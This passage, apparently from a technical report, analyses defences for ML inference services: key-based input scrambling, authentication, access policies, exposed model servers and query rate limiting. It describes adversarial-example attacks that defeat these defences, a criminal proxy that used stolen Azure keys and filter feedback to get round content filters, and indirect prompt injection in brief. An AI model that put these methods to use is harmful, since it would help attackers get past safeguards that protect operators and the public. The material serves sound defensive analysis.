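FFX encryption also changes 24 of the 48 values, but it replaces each one using a format-preserving cipher, which turns a number into another of the same format, in this case up to three digits. The password determines which number from 0 to 999 replaces each value from 0 to 255, and the software then rescales the results. Because there are only 256 possible inputs, the service can store the replacements in a small table, and the extra computation is negligible.

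Shuffling and flipping preserve the size of an attacker's change. If the attacker raises a value from 100 to 108, shuffling moves the 108 elsewhere, and flipping turns the rise of 8 into a fall of 8. FFX can turn a small change into a large one, because it might replace 100 with 731 and 108 with 58.

### Why this is not encryption for secrecy

A good cipher makes a picture look like random noise to anyone without the key. A model could not learn anything from that noise, so a key-based defence has to leave patterns in the picture. It does this by scrambling every block of every picture in the same way, so identical blocks remain identical.

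Shuffling the values within each block does not change their average, and the blocks stay in place. A shuffled picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore still contains a blurry grey version of the original, at 56 by 56 pixels.

The key would also be easy to find if the scrambled pictures leaked. An attacker could submit a picture in which one block contains the values 0 to 47, once each. The position of each value in the scrambled block would then reveal the entire scrambling order. Taran and colleagues therefore insist that nobody outside the service may see the output of the transformation.

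If the provider holds the key, the client sends an ordinary picture and the provider scrambles it on arrival. The scrambling is meant to hide the model's gradients from the client, and the provider still sees the original picture.

### The results from 2020

AprilPyone and Kiya attacked their models with projected gradient descent (PGD), using a budget of 8 out of 255. They gave the attacker the model's parameters and the scrambling algorithm, but he had to use a key of his own choosing. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, they obtained these results:

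| Model | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | PGD success on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | PGD success on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.45% | 100% | 73.70% | 100% |
| Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% | 72.41% | 5.69% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 4.64% | 72.63% | 6.56% |
| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 1.96% | 72.18% | 3.77% |

With FFX, the attack reduced accuracy only from 92.30% to 91.48% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.18% to 71.43% on ImageNet. A fast form of adversarial training did far worse on CIFAR-10, with 83.80% accuracy on clean pictures and 46.44% under attack. However, the comparison favours the keyed models, because the attacker could compute the gradients of the adversarially trained model but had the wrong key for the others.

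AprilPyone and Kiya knew that adaptive attacks had broken many earlier defences, so they designed several such attacks themselves. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10, again with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels.

| Attack | Shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try random keys on one picture | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Try random keys on a batch of pictures | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
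| Improve a guessed key step by step | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| Alter the scrambled picture, then unscramble it with the guessed key | 3.87% | 78.22% | not reported |
| Combine the gradients for 30 different keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Prepare the attack on a substitute model with another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

The stepwise search almost completely defeated bit flipping. It started with a random key, swapped two entries, and kept the swap if the model then classified a batch of pictures more accurately. The search went through all 1,128 pairs of entries ten times, making about 11,000 trials, whereas trying every key would have taken 32 trillion. The attacker could tell from the model's accuracy when a key was getting closer to the right one, which a good cipher never allows. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that this attack requires the model's parameters.

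Some of the other tests were probably too easy for the defence. In the first, the search ended as soon as the model labelled a single picture correctly. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so a wrong key can easily produce the right label by chance, and the attacker then continues with a useless key. In FFX, different passwords generally produce different replacement tables, but AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker assume any password, arguing that the choice makes no difference when the length is fixed at three digits. Using the wrong table may help explain why the stepwise search failed against FFX but succeeded against bit flipping, which has the same number of keys.

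AprilPyone and Kiya also assumed that none of these attackers ever sees an answer the model has computed with the correct key. An ordinary customer of an inference service does see such answers.

### Attacks that ignore the key

The same researchers dropped that assumption about six weeks later. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, let the attacker send ordinary pictures to a service that scrambled them with the correct key. They used gradient-free attacks, which need only the model's scores. Two of these attacks, NATTACK and SPSA, had also been part of the earlier tests, so the results for pixel shuffling can be compared directly:

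| Attack | Success when the attacker has to use his own key | Success when the service applies the correct key |
|---|---|---|
| NATTACK | 0.20% | 99.90% |
| SPSA | 3.00% | 99.71% |

A third attack, Square, succeeded 98.86% of the time with 2,000 queries per picture. The scrambled model was hardly more difficult to fool than the undefended one, on which Square succeeded 99.19% of the time. Reordering all the pixels, as Taran and colleagues had proposed, failed just as badly. The test did not include FFX, but nothing in the method of attack depends on how the service scrambles the pictures. In the published version, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *Ensemble of Key-Based Models*, state plainly that key-based defences cannot defend against gradient-free attacks. (The first author of these papers appears under both names, AprilPyone and MaungMaung.)

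The attacker succeeds because he is looking for a change to the picture, and he does not need to find the key for that. Let t(x, K) be the picture x after scrambling with the key K. The attacker wants a change d such that

f(t(x + d, K)) ≠ y,

where y is the correct label. The service computes the left-hand side for him whenever he submits an altered picture, because it scrambles hostile requests along with all the others. From outside, the scrambling and the classifier act as a single model with some unknown parameters, and the key is just one of them.

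A small example shows that even an unguessable key need not change the model's mistakes. A block has the four values 100, 40, 200 and 60, and an undefended model adds the first and third and subtracts the other two:

100 − 40 + 200 − 60 = 200.

The key changes the order to 200, 100, 60, 40. A model trained on scrambled blocks can learn to add the first two values and subtract the last two, which again gives 200. Now an attacker changes each original value by 8 and submits 92, 48, 192 and 68. The undefended model computes

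92 − 48 + 192 − 68 = 168.

The service scrambles the altered block to 192, 92, 68, 48, and the keyed model computes

192 + 92 − 68 − 48 = 168.

If the decision boundary is at 180, the same change fools both models. The argument holds for any reversible scrambling. A network that unscrambles its input and then does exactly what the undefended model does will give the same answer for every picture, including adversarial examples. Training on scrambled pictures may produce a network with different weaknesses, but the number of possible keys doesn't guarantee this.

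The 2020 results for bit flipping already pointed this way. Larger blocks have many more possible keys, yet the PGD attack with the wrong key worked much better on them:

| Block size | Approximate size of the key | PGD success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 10 bits | 9.62% |
| 4 by 4 | 45 bits | 4.64% |
| 8 by 8 | 188 bits | 84.34% |
| 16 by 16 | 763 bits | 98.98% |

One possible explanation is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it cannot easily learn which positions in a large block are inverted. It may instead learn features that work for almost any selection of positions. Gradients computed with a wrong key would then be about as useful to an attacker as those computed with the right one.

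An attacker who has stolen the model's parameters may not need to query the service at all. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) developed an attack for this case in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*. The attacker replaces the secret transformation with a new network and trains it on ordinary labelled pictures, while keeping the stolen classifier unchanged. The new network learns to turn plain pictures into inputs the classifier labels correctly, without having to reproduce the real scrambling. The attacker can then compute gradients through both networks and run PGD on them together. Rusu and colleagues report that this defeated an existing key-based defence that others had assumed to be robust. They cite AprilPyone and Kiya's block-wise pixel shuffling as an example of why cryptographic principles alone are not enough.

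If an attacker fools a keyed model without having either the correct key or answers computed with it, as Rusu and colleagues did, this contradicts the claim that keyed models are robust as long as the key stays secret. A successful attack that uses the key or such answers is consistent with what AprilPyone and Kiya had already found.

### Who holds the key

In the journal version of their first paper, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) describe two ways to use the key. In the first, which they suggest for self-driving cars, the provider keeps the key and scrambles every input. They concede that gradient-free attacks are possible here because the attacker gets answers computed with the correct key. In the second, which they suggest for image-recognition APIs, the client must supply the key with each request. An attacker who supplies a wrong key learns little about how the model behaves with the right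 one.

The low attack success rates from 2020 apply to the second arrangement, and only to attackers without the key. AprilPyone and Kiya confirmed that both white-box and black-box attacks succeed 100% of the time with the correct key. A paying customer receives the key and can therefore attack the model as if it had no defence.

Giving the key to client services does not necessarily keep strangers from reaching the model. If a photo-sharing site holds the key for a moderation service, it supplies the key with every picture its users upload, so a stranger can upload an adversarial picture and have it scrambled correctly without having the key. If he can see whether the site accepts his picture, he can also learn from the result, though much more slowly than from a score.

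A scrambling key that the client must present works like a password, but it is much harder to replace than an ordinary one. The provider can cancel one customer's API key in a moment without affecting anyone else. All of a model's customers share its scrambling key, and the provider must retrain the model to change it. Giving each customer a separate key would require a separate model for each.

*SpanKey* (2026) explicitly uses keys for access control. The network works properly only with a valid key, which is any combination of a few secret directions. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy was 18.3% without a key and 99.2% with a valid one. There are infinitely many valid keys, but an attacker who knows the directions can get a working one on the first try by combining them at random. Three hundred steps of optimisation improved the result by only 0.1 percentage points. The test measured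 whether an outsider could use the model, not whether an altered picture could fool it.

### Ensembles, secret layers and LINAC

To defend against gradient-free attacks, AprilPyone and Kiya used several models with different keys. In their best version, nine models vote on the label. One scrambles blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and supplies the scores that the customer sees, while the other eight scramble blocks of 2 by 2. An attacker who uses these scores to guide an attack learns how to fool the first model, but the same changes to the input often do not fool the others.

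This ensemble labelled 95.56% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, slightly more than the undefended model. The SPSA attack succeeded 8.90% of the time, NATTACK 1.73% and Square 0.82%. The differences between the models seem to matter more than their number, since SPSA succeeded 58.33% of the time when all nine models used 2-by-2 blocks.

But all three attacks rely on scores, and the customer also receives the final label, which all nine models decide by vote. An attack that uses only labels would search for a picture that fools the majority, so the first model's scores could not mislead the attacker. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test such an attack. A model that shuffles 16 by 16 blocks is right only about 76% of the time, so honest customers will sometimes get scores that disagree with the label. The service also has to run nine models for each request.

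In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) set out to build a defence that developers could add to an existing model. They started with a public ImageNet model that divides a picture into patches of 7 by 7 pixels. They retrained only its first layer, which converts the patches into internal values, and its last layer, which selects the label. They trained both layers on shuffled pictures and kept them secret. Retraining took a single pass through the data, so the developers could prepare five pairs of layers, each with its own key, and have the service choose a pair at random for each request.

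The undefended model was right on 80.15% of clean pictures and on none of those altered to fool it. With one secret pair of layers, the model was right on 71.98% of clean pictures. MaungMaung and colleagues then prepared attacks in two ways:

| Where the attacker prepared the pictures | New defence | Earlier keyed model |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | 64.74% accuracy | 66.95% accuracy |
| A copy retrained with a guessed key | 70.65% accuracy | 10.06% accuracy |

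The earlier defence failed when the attacker trained a copy with a different key, although the same kind of attack had rarely succeeded on CIFAR-10 in 2020. The new defence did better against this attacker than against one who used the public model. But an attacker who knows about the defence can still use the public model, which is simpler, so the result against trained copies overstates the protection. In a further test, the attacker prepared pictures on several copies at once. The success rate rose from 8.46% with one copy to 14.77% with five, and MaungMaung and colleagues did not report results for more than five.

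The retrained first layer also shows that a large key alone guarantees little. Because the blocks and the patches are the same size, developers could rearrange the weights of the public first layer to match the shuffling. The keyed model would then be as accurate as the public one, and the same adversarial examples would fool it. The secret layers in the experiment evidently differed from such a rearranged layer, since accuracy on clean pictures fell by about eight percentage points. The protection seems to come from how the keyed model differs from the public one, which an attacker could study by querying the service. None of the reported attacks did so, and MaungMaung and colleagues acknowledge that the defence needs more adaptive testing.

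Rusu and colleagues proposed a more elaborate transformation called LINAC, which trains a small neural network on every picture the service receives:

1. A secret 64-bit number determines the small network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the pixels.
2. The network learns to produce the colour of each pixel from its position in the picture.
3. For each pixel, the service takes the values from one of the network's middle layers and uses them in place of the colour.
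4. The classifier, which learned from pictures transformed in the same way, labels the result.

The transformation also loses some information because the network reproduces the picture only approximately. Putting the pixels back in order cannot undo it, and an attacker without the secret number cannot compute it exactly. LINAC hindered several common attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 out of 255. The attack that replaces the secret transformation with a trained network was the most successful, but LINAC hindered it too.

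Rusu and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that their classifier is robust. They assume, as AprilPyone and Kiya did, that the attacker has the model's parameters but would have to guess the key to get answers from the complete system. A public inference service gives those answers to every customer. The service would also have to train a small network for each request, which takes far more computation than rearranging 48 numbers.

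## What does checking who may use the service achieve?

Authentication establishes who sent a request, which keeps people without valid credentials from querying the model. Authorisation decides what that sender may do, and a good policy keeps customers from replacing the model or reading each other's requests. Neither detects whether the picture or text in a request is an attack.

### Proving who is calling

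The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that the client sends with every request. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes the ones for its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models. Each key consists of 52 random letters and digits. Even without capital letters, that allows

36^52 ≈ 10^81

different keys, so guessing one is hopeless. Stealing one is much easier, and the thief can use it until the customer replaces it. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves write programs that search public code for them. Microsoft advises customers with serious applications to switch to Entra ID, its identity service, or at least to replace their keys regularly. Even so, keys are still the default for most Azure services.

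A short-lived token reduces the damage from theft. The client logs in to an identity service, which issues the token, a signed statement of who the client is, what roles it has and when the token expires. The client sends the token with its requests, and the inference service checks the signature and expiry time. If a token expires at 11:00 and a thief copies it at 10:45, he has 15 minutes to use it, whereas a stolen API key may work for months. But if he also steals the password the client logs in with, he can get new tokens.

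Mutual TLS requires the client to present a certificate, whereas ordinary TLS requires one only from the gateway. The client also signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, and the gateway checks the signature against the certificate to prove that the client holds the key. The client never sends the key itself, so someone who reads the gateway's logs finds nothing they can reuse. The operator has to issue, renew and revoke a certificate for every client, so the method suits a few hundred companies' servers better than millions of people with browsers.

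None of these methods helps if an attacker controls the client's computer, because the attacker can send requests from it with the client's credentials. They also fail if a request can reach the model server without being checked, as it can through the addresses that vLLM's API key does not protect.

### Deciding what each caller may do

Under role-based rules, the operator gives permissions to roles, such as customer or auditor, and assigns each person or program to a role. Attribute-based rules add conditions about the sender, the thing requested or the circumstances. If 200 customers each have their own version of a model, a purely role-based policy needs 200 roles to stop them from using each other's models, while an attribute-based policy needs only the condition that the customer making the request owns the model. Roles are easier to review, though, and conditions can allow or block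 the wrong requests if the data they use is wrong.

The company that rents out the image classifier might adopt this policy:

```
Refuse every request except these:

1. A customer may run inference
     if the customer's contract covers the model.

2. A release engineer may load or replace a model
     if the request comes from the internal network
     and a second engineer has approved this exact file.

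3. An auditor may read logs
     if an open case names the customer whose logs they are.
```

Suppose that three requests arrive, all with valid credentials:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A photo-sharing site sends a picture to the moderation model, which its contract covers | Allow | Rule 1 applies |
| A release engineer on the internal network asks to replace the moderation model with a file whose hash differs from the approved one | Refuse | The role is right, but a condition of rule 2 fails |
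| The photo-sharing site asks for the logs, to see which pictures received borderline scores | Refuse | No rule lets a customer read logs |

The second request shows why a role may not be enough. Someone who steals the engineer's credentials has the right role but still needs access to the internal network and a colleague's approval of the file. The third request fails because the policy denies anything it does not list, so the operator did not have to anticipate that request.

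Logs need their own access rule because they can contain everything customers have sent. Microsoft stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days by default to investigate abuse. According to the complaint, employees can see only flagged material, and they must use a specially secured computer and get a manager's approval for each period of access.

Azure also separates running models from managing them. One API creates resources and deploys models, a second handles fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's data) and file uploads, and a third runs inference. According to the complaint, API keys are for data-plane requests, a category that includes both the second and third APIs. If so, a key stolen from a program that only runs inference might also let the thief start fine-tuning. The example policy would prevent this because rule 1 covers only inference.

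### Why the management interface matters most

An attacker who can replace the model does not need to search for adversarial examples. He can install a model g that behaves like the original f except on pictures with a mark of his choosing:

g(x) = "harmless" if x contains the mark, and g(x) = f(x) otherwise.

Any picture with the mark now passes moderation, whoever uploads it. The operator's accuracy tests will show nothing unusual unless a test picture contains the mark. Validation and encryption do not help either, because the requests are valid and the server runs the installed model correctly. Changing a setting can be enough, even without any change to the model. If the service blocks pictures that score above 0.5 for violence, raising the threshold to 0.99 lets most of them through.

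For an application built on a language model, the equivalent is access to its instructions and connections. Marr reports in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that the security company Intruder searched for exposed AI software and found 92 open installations of Flowise, a program for assembling chatbots and agents from components. A visitor could have rewritten their workflows, redirected their traffic or changed their answers. One installation belonged to a company that supplied chatbots to other businesses, so a single change could have affected several firms' customers. Flowise hid the values of stored passwords and keys from visitors, but Marr points out that an intruder might still have used the connected tools.

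Some software offers inference and management through the same interface. Ollama, for example, accepts both prompts and commands to create and delete models, and requires no login by default. An operator who opens it to the internet so that colleagues can ask questions therefore also lets strangers delete or replace the model. A gateway in front of Ollama can forward only the inference commands, but the operator has to set one up. File-handling flaws like those described earlier in model servers can also let an outsider who has no permission to replace the model take control of it.

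Many servers contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, through which administrators can restart or reinstall the machine remotely. This is another management interface below the model server, and the operator may never use it. *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Lava found internet-exposed controllers that gave out data derived from a password before login. An attacker can test password guesses against this data on their own hardware. A machine with eight graphics cards needed 32 seconds for the short factory passwords used by one manufacturer, HPE.

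These were servers of all kinds, not only those that run AI models, and a reachable controller has not necessarily been broken into. One login page carried a ransom note, so an intruder had at least been able to edit that page. Guarding the model server's management interface protects very little if the operator leaves a factory password on the controller.

### How often the check is missing

Surveys of exposed servers often report how many a stranger can reach. This count is higher than the number of servers that will process a stranger's requests, because it includes servers that return a login page as well as those that run any prompt they receive.

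*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, is the largest survey of reachable servers. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, worked on it with Censys, which scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so someone had probably changed a setting on each host, perhaps without realising how widely this exposed it.

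The total is cumulative, and far fewer hosts were online at any one time. Of all the hosts counted, 36% appeared only once in the scans, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Some machines may also be counted more than once, because home internet providers often give customers new addresses. SentinelLABS says the hosts often lack authentication but does not measure how many do. Over 48% of the hosts reported being able to call tools, which makes an open server more dangerous, depending on the model's permissions.

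Intruder did test whether servers would accept anyone. Its researchers started with certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for TLS. They picked out names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm", and obtained about two million hosts with a million exposed services. A version of the report that The Hacker News (2026) published in May gives the same total. That is the number of services Intruder scanned. The numbers that let a visitor in without a login were far smaller:

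| Software | Reachable | Open without a login | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow (builds agents) | over 300 | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise (builds agents) | over 2,650 | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI (chat interface) | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

Default settings probably explain much of the difference. Open WebUI requires a login unless the operator turns it off, whereas an Ollama operator has to add one. Marr read the source code of several projects whose installations were open and found that they also start without authentication by default.

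For Ollama, the researchers sent the word "Hello" to servers that listed a model, and 31% replied. This is better evidence than a count of open ports. The figure is probably a minimum, because a server that didn't reply may have been too slow or short of memory rather than protected by a login. Comparing it with the 18% that Cisco found in September 2025 can't establish the rising trend Marr sees, because the two surveys chose their servers differently. Intruder's sample leaves out every server whose name doesn't suggest what it runs, so it probably misses many home computers.

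Applying the 31% to SentinelLABS's total would give about 54,000 open hosts, while applying it to the stable core would give about 7,000. These guesses are so far apart that the headline number is a poor guide to the danger on a given day.

Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that four scans by Lava between March and May 2026 found more than 2,000 servers with an open copy of DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA monitoring program that publishes data about a server's graphics processors. The servers' data listed over 12,000 processors, worth an estimated $100 million. None of the servers required a login, but a scan recognises this program by the data it returns, so it would probably have missed any copy behind a login. The survey therefore can't show what share of all installations are open.

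Visitors to these servers could not query or change a model, but they could see what hardware an organisation had and how busy it was, which might help them time an attack on availability. About a quarter of the servers also offered diagnostic functions, and enough simultaneous requests to these could crash the monitoring and slow down the models on the same machine. NVIDIA has since fixed the flaw and turned those functions off by default.

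Responsibility for these servers was often unclear. At one cloud provider, Voltage Park, customers had installed all 71 open copies. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's technology chief said that customers who rent such machines often do not know what they are inheriting or exposing.

### Stolen keys and resold access

When a service requires a credential, thieves look for a valid one. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. It sued unnamed defendants that December, and in February 2025 it named four people from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several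 price levels; and users.

According to the complaint, the scheme worked like this:

1. Members of the group obtained keys belonging to several Azure customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.
2. A user typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, which required no programming skill.
3. The program sent the description to the group's reverse proxy, which forwarded it to Azure. The request carried a stolen key and imitated one from the real customer.
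4. Azure accepted the key and generated the image if its content filters allowed it.
5. The proxy saved the image and passed it back to the user. The system could also remove the data that marked the image as AI-generated.

The program also told users when a filter had rejected their description. Microsoft says this helped the group work out how to get around the filters, and that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

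These are a plaintiff's allegations, and some details are uncertain. The announcement says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, while the complaint says nobody knows exactly how it obtained all the keys. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a proxy with over 3,500 users, which would make this a large business, but the sender may have been a rival.

The key check worked as intended, since every key was genuine. Short-lived tokens would have been much less valuable to a reseller, whose buyers expect lasting access. With mutual TLS, the thieves would have had to steal a private key, which customers have no reason to put in a request. Restricting requests to the customers' networks could also have helped, because the proxy was outside them.

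Other resellers look for servers that require no credentials. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Pillar observed with honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about five weeks. Automated scanners found open model servers, and computers linked to a marketplace called silver.inc tested those servers two to eight hours later, on average. The marketplace offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

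A session can be a single probe, so 35,000 sessions are not necessarily 35,000 thefts. The delay between scanning and testing also does not prove that one group did both, and Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the resellers may simply read public scan results. Their main recommendation, to require a login on every model server, is still sound because the servers would no longer be easy targets. However, the attackers also tried placeholder keys such as "sk-test", so a login adds almost no protection if the operator never changes the example key from a manual.

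### What a genuine login cannot show

Under the example policy, the photo-sharing site's request to classify a picture would get the same decision if the picture were an adversarial example. The site has a contract and a valid token, and altering the picture would not make the request fail any condition in rule 1. An attacker can also open an account under his own name, pay for it and stay within his permissions.

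The credential may also identify someone other than the attacker. The moderation service can identify the photo-sharing site but not the people who upload pictures to it. If one of them sends adversarial examples, the service can only block the whole site or ask it to investigate. If the site attached a pseudonym for each uploader to its requests, the service could refuse pictures from that person alone. This only works if the site checks its own users, since a blocked uploader could otherwise open a new account in a minute.

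With indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no account to close. The owner of the email assistant logs in properly and asks for a summary of the day's messages, one of which contains hostile instructions. The instructions could also be in a supplier's report that she forwards to the assistant herself. Stronger authentication would make it more certain that the request came from her, but it would not identify who wrote the message or report.

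Authentication still helps after a customer attacks the service. The operator can find the account's earlier requests, close the account and sometimes take its owner to court. Query limits also depend on authentication, since each query has to be counted against the customer who sent it.

### Identity checks or open access

A provider may want to check more than whether a key is valid before giving access to its most capable models. The Azure OpenAI Service already restricts access to customers who meet Microsoft's criteria, and they must give accurate names and contact details. Only customers who pass a further review may fully control the content filters. This graded approach has an advantage over one rule for everyone, because most customers never need the riskier functions and so avoid the stricter checks.

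Such restrictions can fail through people with legitimate access. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group for testing, and members of a private online forum gained access the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's earlier practices. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. The account comes from one unnamed person, though screenshots and a live demonstration supported it. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

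A customer's mistake can also let strangers use a commercial model. Marr reports that 518 of the models Intruder identified on Ollama servers were connections to commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If such a server requires no login, a stranger can use the commercial model through the operator's account, and the provider will have checked only the operator's identity.

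Still, a forum with a contractor's password has far fewer people than the whole internet, and the provider can cancel the password. A provider cannot cut off access to a model whose parameters anyone can download. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions that removed a model's safety restrictions, and no provider could close their accounts. The models on these hosts were mostly small, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so they probably give a criminal much less help than the strongest hosted models. SentinelLABS also acknowledges that open models allow research and uses that hosted services cannot match.

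Identity checks also burden honest users. A researcher without a well-known employer may fail them, a dissident may not dare to try, and a break-in exposes more if the provider stores both names and prompts. Checks are hard to justify when people can download a model that is at least as capable, because a criminal who fails the check will download that one instead. They are much easier to justify for a model that can do serious harm and has no open equivalent, even though some people will get around them. This justification weakens as open models catch up, so a provider should review its checks whenever a comparable model becomes available to download.

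## Can limits on queries stop an attack built by trial and error?

Limits on queries make an attack by trial and error slower and more expensive, but an attacker with enough accounts and patience can often finish it anyway. They do nothing against an attack prepared on another model. An operator can cap the number of requests, return less information with each answer, or use stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones to recognise an attack in progress.

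### How an attacker learns from the answers

A black-box attacker cannot compute the model's gradient, but he can estimate it from the answers. Suppose that the moderation model gives a picture a violence score of 0.970. The attacker adds a faint pattern u to the picture, multiplied by a small number h, and asks again. If s is the score, then

(s(x + hu) − s(x)) / h

estimates how quickly the pattern changes the score. If the new score is 0.966 with h = 2, the estimate is −0.002, so the pattern helps him. Testing every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture separately would take 150,528 queries, so practical attacks change many values at once.

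If the service returns only a label, many attacks start with a picture that gets the wrong label and make it more like the original while the label stays wrong. Whether the service returns scores or only labels, the attacker sends a long series of similar pictures, most of which are useful only because the attacker chose them using earlier answers.

### Rate limits and their arithmetic

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Each customer has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a minute. (These tokens have nothing to do with the word fragments in a language model.) Every request uses up one token, and the service refuses or delays requests when the bucket is empty. In t minutes, a customer can therefore send at most

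b + rt

requests. With b = 20 and r = 1, someone who has been idle can upload an album of 20 pictures at once, but after that only one a minute. A simpler limit of 60 requests per clock hour has a loophole, because a customer can send 60 requests at 10:59 and another 60 at 11:00.

OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. If each account is limited to one query a minute, an attacker with one account needs about a week, which gives the operator time to notice. An attacker with 100 accounts needs to send only 100 queries from each, which takes 100 minutes. Some queries depend on earlier answers, so the attack may take longer than that.

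OWASP also recommends a cap on total queries from all customers. This works for a small service, but a large one has to set the cap so high that an attacker's share is hard to notice. If 5,000 customers may each send one query a minute, an attacker's 100 extra accounts raise the possible total by only 2%. With a tighter cap, the attacker's queries could use up the allowance and lock out honest customers. Making accounts harder to get, for example through identity checks at registration, may be more effective.

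Commercial limits can also be far higher than one query a minute. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) noted that Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes. A strict limit is easier to accept where requests arrive slowly, as with medical scans, but it would be dangerous in a service that helps dispatch ambulances.

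### How many queries different attacks need

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured how many queries several attacks needed to make a model give a picture a particular wrong label. The table uses their median for the fastest attack in each category. The first three rows follow OWASP's estimates, and the slow attack in the last row comes from Chen and colleagues. The times assume that each account sends one query a minute and that the work is divided perfectly among the accounts.

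| Attack | Queries before it succeeds | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | None before the final upload | No delay | No delay |
| Prompt injection prepared in advance | 1 | No delay | No delay |
| Adversarial patch (a conspicuous change to a small area) | Tens | Under 2 hours | About a minute |
| Small photograph, service returns scores | 760 | 13 hours | 8 minutes |
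| Small photograph, labels only | 957 | 16 hours | 10 minutes |
| Large photograph, service returns scores | 3,066 | 51 hours | 31 minutes |
| Large photograph, labels only | 12,625 | 9 days | 2 hours |
| Small photograph, a slow label-only attack | 325,200 | 226 days | 54 hours |

The altered pictures that Zhang and colleagues used against commercial moderation services were transfer attacks, so no limit on queries would have prevented them. The email assistant is similarly exposed if a stranger has already found a wording that works on the same language model. A rate limit can slow down someone who has to develop an injection on the target, which may take dozens or hundreds of attempts.

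Adversarial training is a better defence against transfer attacks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on models with such defences. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model but only 2.17% of the time against one with a defence from 2020. Attackers can regain some of that success by preparing their images on a robust model, which raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points.

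Chen and colleagues also recommend combining query monitoring with adversarial training. In their test, the training reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but it raised the model's error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### What hiding the confidence score changes

A service can also reveal less with each answer. A score with four decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, so one answer can give an attacker up to 13 bits of information. A label of "violent" or "harmless" gives at most one bit.

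Results from *Blacklight* suggest that returning only labels, without scores, slows attackers but doesn't stop them. On small photographs, one attack needed a median of 1,961 queries in the version that used scores and 6,447 in the label-only version. But a different label-only attack needed just 957, so a better algorithm more than made up for the missing scores. On large photographs, the fastest label-only attack needed about four times as many queries as the fastest attack with scores, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the two attacks measured the change to a picture differently.

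Hiding scores makes the service less useful to honest customers. A photo-sharing site may want to send pictures that score between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human moderator, which it cannot do with labels alone. The service could round the scores, or give them to the site on the condition that uploaders never see them.

### Recognising an attack in progress

Stateful detection relies on the similarity between the attacker's queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts, which work together like this:

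1. A program E turns each new picture x into a short summary E(x).
2. The service compares the summary with those of earlier queries in its store.
3. If the distance between E(x) and the summary of any earlier query is below a threshold, the service treats the new query as part of an attack.
4. It then refuses to answer or closes the account. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

The detectors for single inputs described earlier have so much trouble with these attacks because each query may look harmless on its own. The series is more suspicious, since few honest customers send 5,000 slightly altered copies of the same photograph.

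Chen and colleagues built the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. A neural network summarised each picture as 256 numbers that changed very little when the picture was rotated or brightened. For each new query, the detector found the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and calculated their average distance from the new one. If that distance was too small, the service closed the account and cleared its history.

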